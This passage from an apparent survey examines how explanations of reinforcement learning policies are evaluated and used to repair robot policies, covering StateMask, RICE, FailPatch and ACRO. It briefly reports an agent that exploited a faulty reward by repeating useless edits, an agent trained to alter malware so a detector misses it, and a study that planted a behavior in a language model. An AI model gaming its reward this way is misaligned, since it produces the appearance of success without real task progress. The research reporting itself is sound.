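Cheng and colleagues also showed 41 people videos of Kick-And-Defend in which different methods highlighted the critical steps, and asked them to choose the explanation that best matched their intuition. 71% chose StateMask when the agent was nearly optimal, and 59% did when it was weaker. Random guessing among the four methods would have given about 25%.

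However, the participants' intuition came from their knowledge of penalty shootouts, not of this policy. Almost anyone would say that the kick decides a penalty, regardless of the kicker. A method that always highlighted the kick could therefore win such a vote without using any information about the policy, even though it would be wrong about a kicker that loses its balance during the run-up.

The vote is least reliable when a policy has learned something strange. For the car that brakes when a dashboard light comes on, most people would find the correct explanation less plausible than one that highlights pedestrians. Weaker agents are more likely to fail for odd reasons, so the lower share for the weaker agent fits this concern, though the difference is only about five people.

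Huber and colleagues raise the same objection to a test that compared saliency maps for a chess program with the pieces that human experts considered important. Agreement would show that the maps match human reasoning, but the program may choose its moves differently. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) also warn in *XRL-Bench* that relying too much on human ratings can favor persuasive explanations, since people tend to prefer simple ones.

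In a more demanding test, people predict the policy's next action and are scored on how often they are right. A misleading explanation should lower their score. But people can also predict well from general knowledge alone, so the test needs situations in which the policy does something unexpected. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) applies this idea to explanations written by language models. Its benchmark, CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, uses questions about a particular policy in an open-world game, and general knowledge of the game is not enough to answer them.

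### Disturbances that are too large or too small

Large disturbances in these tests, like the shifts in TCR, can put the robot in states it never normally visits. For example, twenty random commands might leave an arm folded behind its own base, and the fall in return would then partly measure how well the policy recovers.

Changing inputs can cause the same problem. Setting a knee angle to zero gives the quadruped's policy a reading that the knee could never produce. Atrey and colleagues also warn about "fat-hand" interventions, which unintentionally change other relevant things. For example, moving a bowl away from the gripper might also move it behind an obstacle.

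*RACCER* (2023) found that 24% of the hypothetical states a generative network produced to explain a grid-world agent were unrealistic. The paper's own method produced only realistic states, but it found one in only about 75% of cases. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022) avoids impossible states by reaching unusual ones only through valid actions. This guarantees that a state is possible but not that it is typical, since valid actions also led to the folded arm.

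Small disturbances avoid this problem, but noise can hide their effects. In the two-angle example, moving $x_2$ away from its best value by 0.2 lowers the return by 0.04, and moving it by 0.1 lowers the return by only 0.01. Suppose other causes make the return vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 0.5. For the difference to equal two standard errors, one would need 1,250 episodes with the larger shift and 1,250 without it. The smaller shift would require 20,000 episodes with it and 20,000 without.

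Halving the disturbance therefore requires 16 times as many episodes. The same is true of any policy whose actions are already close to the best ones, because small changes in action barely affect the return near its peak. In a simulator, repeating the same random events with and without the disturbance can reduce the noise, but this is impossible on a real robot. Testing several sizes of disturbance is useful because a ranking that holds only for the largest ones may reflect recovery from unusual states more than ordinary control.

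### When methods disagree

An engineer who applies several methods to one policy will probably get several rankings. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks in which the median rank correlation between methods was below 0.5 (1 would mean the same order). Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they may measure different things, as integrated gradients of a pressure command and Shapley values of the return do. The paper recommends first checking that the methods explain the same output, group the inputs in the same way and treat hidden inputs alike. However, a method that gives different rankings in repeated runs with the same settings is unstable.

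Disagreement can also arise when a method explains a second model rather than the policy itself. Xiong and colleagues' TabularSHAP trains decision trees to imitate a policy, then calculates Shapley values for the trees. EDGE explains a model that predicts the result of an episode. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that even when models make the same predictions, the same explanation method can assign credit differently depending on the type of model. So even if the trees imitate the policy accurately, they may not use the same inputs.

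A model can have high accuracy and still be useless. In the Pong experiments by Guo and colleagues, a recurrent network predicted the winner correctly in 88.9% of test episodes, but it was so biased towards wins that it couldn't recognize losses, so an explanation of it could not show why the agent lost. Yet its saliency scores were perfectly stable, which means they didn't change when Guo and colleagues added a little noise to the input. The basic version of EDGE, which uses the same weights for every episode, was also perfectly stable. Passing a stability test doesn't show that an explanation is right, because an explanation that never changes will always pass.

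Measures of fidelity can also disagree. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes such measures by which comparisons they make, how they assess each one and how they combine the results. It shows that any two of three criteria can rank explanations differently. Guo and colleagues' score can produce a similar conflict. Suppose one method picks a run covering 2% of an episode, and randomizing it changes the return by 5% of the maximum. Another method picks a run covering 10%, and randomizing it changes the return by 20%. The shorter run scores higher, 0.92 against 0.69, although randomizing the longer one changes the return four times as much. An engineer looking for the most dangerous part of a movement would want the longer run.

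### Benchmarks and known answers

Shared benchmarks at least ensure that researchers compare methods on the same policies. XRL-Bench provides six games, including CartPole and Lunar Lander, and seven methods for ranking state variables. Its fidelity measures mask or perturb the variables that a method ranks as important or unimportant and check how much the policy's output changes. They therefore test how much a variable matters to the action, not to the return. One of them can replace variables with zeros, so a variable that is already close to zero will seem unimportant even if the policy depends on it heavily.

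Systems with known answers allow a stricter test. Kekić and colleagues used artificial causal models, and *XAI-Units* (2025) provides networks for which a formula gives the correct credit for each input. But as with integrated gradients, these answers depend on the baseline, so a method that uses a different baseline can get a low score without being wrong.

Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a known behavior in a language model during reinforcement learning and tested whether several methods could find the training episodes that caused it. A control that ranked training steps only by the size of their weight updates, ignoring the behavior, did 4.2 to 4.5 times better than chance. In two of three runs, it matched or beat the best method designed for the task. Without this control, the results would have looked like successful explanations.

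None of these benchmarks includes a robot arm or a legged robot, but such controls would be easy to add to robot studies. For the table tennis arm, one could mark the ten steps before contact as critical in every episode. This rule uses no information about the policy, yet it would probably do well in a test that replaces the arm's commands with random actions at the marked steps. A method that can't beat this rule has not found anything specific to the policy.

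## Do these explanations help to repair a robot's policy?

An engineer who knows which time steps decide an episode can try to repair the policy by giving it more practice at those steps. Cheng and colleagues tried this with StateMask in 2023. They replayed recorded games up to the start of the most critical sequence of steps, then continued training the policy from there to the end of the game. The win rate rose by 2.42 percentage points in You-Shall-Not-Pass, 1.87 in Pong and 0.47 in the card game DouDizhu.

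Critical steps from EDGE, the lazy-gap and Value-max led to smaller gains, at most 1.07 points in You-Shall-Not-Pass. But even StateMask's gain there is small compared with the 35.9 points that the same agent lost when it acted randomly at the most critical 10% of steps. A step can be critical because the policy already does the right thing there, in which case more practice teaches it little. The results also compare only explanation methods with each other, so they don't show what the same amount of ordinary training would have achieved. (Retraining the quadruped with fewer inputs tested a ranking of sensors, but it simplified working policies and didn't repair faulty ones.)

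### RICE: mixing critical states with ordinary starts

*RICE*, from 2024, builds on StateMask's retraining and includes the missing comparison. It works as follows:

1. With probability $p$, run the original policy for one episode, use a mask network to find the most critical state, and reset the simulator to that state. Otherwise, start the episode in the usual way.
2. Let the policy act from there until the episode ends, and add a bonus to the reward for reaching unfamiliar states.
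3. Update the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and repeat.

The bonus comes from two extra networks. One, $f$, keeps its random initial weights, while the other, $\hat f$, learns to reproduce its output. The second network makes small errors in states it has often seen and larger ones in new states, so its error can serve as a measure of novelty:

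$$R'_t = R_t + \lambda \left\lVert f(s_{t+1}) - \hat f(s_{t+1}) \right\rVert^2$$

The mixture of starting states guards against overfitting. A policy in use always begins from an ordinary start, but the same network weights determine its actions in every state. Training only from the middle of episodes can therefore spoil the policy's behavior at the beginning. A test outside robotics shows this clearly. The agent edits malicious programs to check whether a detector still recognizes them, and it succeeds if the detector fails:

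| Further training | Start of test episodes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | ordinary | 33.8% |
| From ordinary starts | ordinary | 38.8% |
| From critical states only | critical states | 50.8% |
| From critical states only | ordinary | 36.2% |
| From the mixture | ordinary | 58.4% |
| From the mixture, with the novelty bonus | ordinary | 68.2% |

The original agent relied almost entirely on one kind of edit. After training only from critical states, it relied almost entirely on another, which worked well in those states but not from the beginning. The agent trained on the mixture used both kinds. Values of $p$ between 0.25 and 0.5 worked best across the test tasks.

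On simulated locomotion and reaching tasks, the explanation added much less. The table gives the average return (higher is better), and the "random states" column shows what RICE achieved when it chose states from the episode at random instead of using the mask:

| Task | Before | More PPO training | RICE, random states | RICE, critical states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 3,559 | 3,639 | 3,649 | 3,664 |
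| Walker2d (two legs) | 3,769 | 3,966 | 3,970 | 3,983 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,024 | 2,133 | 2,132 | 2,139 |
| Reacher (two-jointed arm) | −5.79 | −3.04 | −3.11 | −2.66 |

Choosing critical states instead of random ones accounts for only 6% to 14% of the total improvement. In Hopper, the difference between critical and random states is also smaller than the standard deviation of the random-state results. Most of the gain came from additional training, which can be done without an explanation.

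The explanation made more difference in simulated driving. RICE raised the return from 10.3 to 17.0 when it used critical states but only to 11.7 when it used random ones, while ordinary PPO training reached 13.4. In one recorded crash, the mask highlighted the moment the car cut across two lanes into another car's path. A single choice like this can determine the outcome of a drive, whereas a walking robot repeats similar movements, so many of its states are probably about equally useful for practice.

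RICE also trains its mask more simply than StateMask does, by maximizing the return plus a bonus for each randomized action. The justification assumes that a random action is never better on average than the policy's own. That is doubtful for the weak agents on which Cheng and colleagues had found this approach less accurate. The assumption did little harm in these tests, since RICE performed about as well with its own mask as with StateMask's.

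In the malware test, an explanation also helped the researchers find a mistake in the training setup. The agent sometimes repeated the same edit and got a similar reward each time, although the mask marked only the first edit as important. This led them to inspect the reward function. The function compared each new version of a program with the original instead of the previous version, so useless repetitions kept earning rewards. After the researchers corrected this and tripled the intermediate rewards, a newly trained agent succeeded in 72.0% of attempts, up from 42.2%. RICE's retraining had reached only 57.5% with the faulty reward. The critical steps were most useful here for finding the mistake, which practicing those steps would not have fixed.

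### Tracing a failure to an earlier decision

The mistake that causes a robot to fail may come well before anything visibly goes wrong. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, using language models that write and revise programs for simulated robots. These programs are the robots' policies. They are readable code, unlike the networks in earlier sections, and call named skills such as locating an object, grasping it or planning a path.

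For the experiments on feedback, the programmer was Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic. It wrote a program, received a report on how the program performed, and revised it. One kind of report covered only the outcome of each episode, another added the outcome of every motion, and a third added the outcome of every skill. The table shows the success rates on layouts that the model had not seen:

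| Task | First program | Report per episode | Report per motion | Report per skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool Hanging | 0% | 7% | 45% | 90% |
| Gear Meshing | 0% | 10% | 80% | 70% |
| Syringe Packing | 0% | 90% | 55% | 50% |
| USB-C Insertion | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Cable Routing | 17% | 17% | 0% | 27% |

In Tool Hanging, the robot has to hang a wrench on a hook by its ring. With one report per episode, the model kept revising the final reaching movement, because that was where the robot missed. The miss was caused by an earlier, wrong estimate of the ring's position. Reports on every motion helped somewhat, but estimating a position involves no motion, so these reports did not cover the faulty step directly. Reports on every skill included the values each skill returned, which exposed the bad estimate.

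In Syringe Packing, the robot drops syringes through a small opening in a box. A syringe lying across the opening shows what went wrong, so the model did not need to trace the failure back to earlier steps. Success was lower with the finer reports, perhaps because they drew attention to irrelevant steps. However, some runs used an earlier scoring rule that counted each episode once instead of counting both syringes, which may account for part of the difference.

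These results suggest that the time resolution should match the decisions an engineer could revise. One report per episode is too coarse if several decisions could have caused the same outcome. Even one report per motion can miss the cause if the faulty decision was not a motion. For the table tennis arm, explaining the backswing, the forward swing and the contact might be more useful than explaining 150 separate time steps. The remedy for over-reliance on gripper readings also works with phases of a movement.

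The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The researchers tested each program on ten new layouts, but a program often solves all ten or none. In USB-C Insertion, this was true of 84% of the selected programs across the study. A difference of 20 points can therefore come from a single program. The rise from 7% to 90% in Tool Hanging is much harder to attribute to chance, especially since the earlier error explains it.

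Even when the report identified the right moment, success depended on how it described the scene. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues varied the description of the objects. Success in Tool Hanging was 25% when the report gave positions and orientations relative to the room, and 63% when it gave the same information relative to the objects, such as the gripper's offset from the wrench. Labeling functional parts, such as the ring, raised it to 90%. The model could have calculated the relative positions itself but often failed to. An engineer given an explanation in terms of raw state variables may have to do the same calculation.

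The benefit also depends on which model makes the repair. In a separate comparison with expert-written skills, Claude Opus 5 started at 45% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 43%. After two rounds with the same kind of feedback, Opus 5 reached 74% and Astra 48%.

### FailPatch: correcting from the first visible mistake

In a VLA, there is no line of code to revise. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FailPatch*, instead train small corrections that act inside a frozen policy:

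1. Run the policy on each task and collect 50 successful and 50 failed attempts.
2. Show GPT-5.5, a model from OpenAI that can read images, one camera frame for each chunk of actions. For every failed attempt, it marks the first chunk with a visible mistake.
3. Label the chunks before that mistake as reliable, along with all chunks from successes without obvious errors. Label the mistake and everything after it as faulty.
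4. Train eight small networks that can each add a correction to the VLA's activations just before they become actions. A router learns to select one of these corrections or none.

A failed attempt shows where the policy went wrong but not what it should have done, so the corrections learn the right actions from successful demonstrations. The router learns to apply no correction in reliable chunks and, in faulty ones, to favor corrections that make the activations more like those from successful attempts.

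For an activation $h$ from a faulty chunk, the method finds the 20 most similar activations from successful attempts and takes the median of each component. If $s$ is the result and $d$ measures distance, the usefulness of a correction $\Delta h$ is

$$a = d(h,s) - d(h+\Delta h,s) - 0.01\lVert\Delta h\rVert^2$$

For example, suppose a correction of length 0.5 reduces the distance from 0.9 to 0.6. Its usefulness is $0.3 - 0.0025 = 0.2975$. This is above the threshold of 0.1, so the router learns to apply a correction in such a state. Another term in the training loss discourages large corrections. After training, the robot needs neither GPT-5.5 nor a separate failure detector.

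The average success rates on four simulated tasks were as follows:

| Policy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original VLA | 49.5% |
| Same correction networks, trained only on demonstrations | 49.25% |
| Outcome of the whole attempt added to the instruction | 40.75% |
| Reliable or faulty label for each chunk added to the instruction | 46.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with PPO | 55.75% |
| FailPatch | 60.5% |
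| FailPatch with mistakes marked by people | 61.0% |

The second row is the most important control. It uses the same networks and number of training steps as FailPatch but no failed attempts, and it gains nothing, so additional training and capacity can't explain FailPatch's 11-point improvement. FailPatch's lead over PPO is less certain, because each figure comes from 400 episodes and a difference of under five points could be due to chance. PPO also needed 12,800 new attempts, while FailPatch used 100 recorded ones per task.

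It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from locating the mistake. Adding outcomes to the instruction worked better with a label for each chunk than with one for the whole attempt, which suggests that timing helps. But both versions did worse than the original policy, and they train the VLA differently from FailPatch. The closest comparison within FailPatch replaces the model's marks with human ones, which made almost no difference. The two sets of marks were within one chunk of each other in 80% of failures, so this shows only that small timing errors do little harm. A stronger test would move every mark to a random chunk. If FailPatch still gained 11 points, the improvement would come from using the failed attempts rather than from locating the mistake in them.

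On a real two-armed robot, success rose from 41.1% to 57.8% over 90 trials, compared with 43.3% for the version trained only on demonstrations. Yu and colleagues tested the methods in separate blocks instead of alternating them, so gradual changes in the setup could have affected the comparison. They acknowledge that a camera may not show the true cause of a failure, for example if an object hides it or it involves contact forces. FailPatch would have the same problem with the wrongly located wrench, because the first visible mistake comes after the bad estimate of the wrench's location.

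### ACRO: returning to an earlier point

A robot can also use an estimate of success while it acts. ACRO, which Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ACRO*, describe, leaves the VLA unchanged and decides when it should go back and try again. It relies on a small network, the critic, that learns from about 1,200 recorded attempts per simulator. The critic estimates $Q(s,a)$, the probability of finishing the task in time if the robot carries out the proposed action, and $V(s)$, the corresponding probability when the policy continues from a given state. The expected benefit of returning to an earlier state $s'$ is

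$$A = V(s') - Q(s,a)$$

If continuing has a 20% chance of success and an earlier state had a 70% chance, returning to that state should raise the chance of success by 50 percentage points. Searching for the best earlier state at every step would take too long, so a classifier first checks the last eight values of $Q$ for signs of failure. If it finds any, ACRO selects the recorded state with the highest $V$ and moves the robot back towards it, taking shortcuts that stay within 2 cm of positions the robot has already visited. The VLA then starts again from a new camera image.

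All return movements count towards the limit on physical steps, so the robot gets no extra time:

| Test | Trials | VLA alone | With ACRO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimplerEnv (simulated tabletop tasks) | 240 | 49.6% | 60.0% | 10.4 points |
| RoboCasa (simulated household tasks) | 600 | 60.7% | 68.0% | 7.3 points |
| Real robot | 60 | 43.3% | 65.0% | 21.7 points |

The large gain on the real robot is only 13 additional successes, seven of them in stacking cubes. The RoboCasa result is based on much more data and includes a control for retries, in which the robot went back at fixed intervals and by a fixed distance. The control made almost as many returns as ACRO, 1.04 per trial against 1.06, but its success rate was 59.5%, slightly below that of the VLA alone. It turned 50 failures into successes and 57 successes into failures, compared with 70 and 26 for ACRO.

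Retrying alone therefore did not help, at least on this schedule. The control also spent twice as many steps on returning, because it retraced the whole path without shortcuts. This probably mattered little, because different return paths gave nearly the same success rate in another experiment, although that experiment allowed more time. The remaining difference combines the effects of when the robot returns and how far back it goes. Testing these separately would require one version that uses ACRO's alarm but goes back a fixed distance, and another that returns on a schedule but chooses its target with the critic.

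Other comparisons suggest that the critic's estimates matter. Lee and colleagues tried four network designs for the critic, and the two best at distinguishing successes from failures also led to the highest task success. On RoboCasa, using the same critic to choose among eight proposed actions raised success to 64.8%, a gain about half as large as ACRO's, but on SimplerEnv it lowered success slightly, to 47.5%.

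ACRO's explanation consists of the time of an alarm and an earlier point from which the robot is more likely to succeed. It does not identify the state variable that went wrong, but a retry may not require this. In one simulated attempt to open a stand mixer, the alarm came at step 130. The robot moved back for 50 steps, and the VLA then opened the mixer in another 44 on its second approach, without anyone needing to know what was wrong with the first.

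ACRO moves the arm back but leaves the objects where they are, so it only works if the scene still allows another attempt. An earlier state's estimate can be too optimistic if the robot has since knocked something over. On RoboCasa, ACRO added 29 successes in 250 attempts to open, close or slide things, but only three in 250 pick-and-place attempts. This could be because a door stays on its hinges after a failed attempt, while a dropped object may end up anywhere. The gain in stacking real cubes shows that retries can help with loose objects too.

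Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Recover*, tested such situations in more than 2,000 simulated scenes left by robot policies that had failed. When the objects were essentially undisturbed and the robot only had to repeat an action, the highest success rate on any group of tasks was 56.9%. When the robot first had to move another object that now blocked the task, the highest was 12.4%. Training two policies on human demonstrations of recovery raised their overall success rates on these scenes by 0.1 to 7.3 percentage points, depending on the policy and the group of tasks.

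The table tennis arm can't retry, because moving the arm back doesn't bring back the ball. A repair has to change the stroke before contact, so it needs to specify which command to change and in which direction, as the omega map does for the pendulum's torque.
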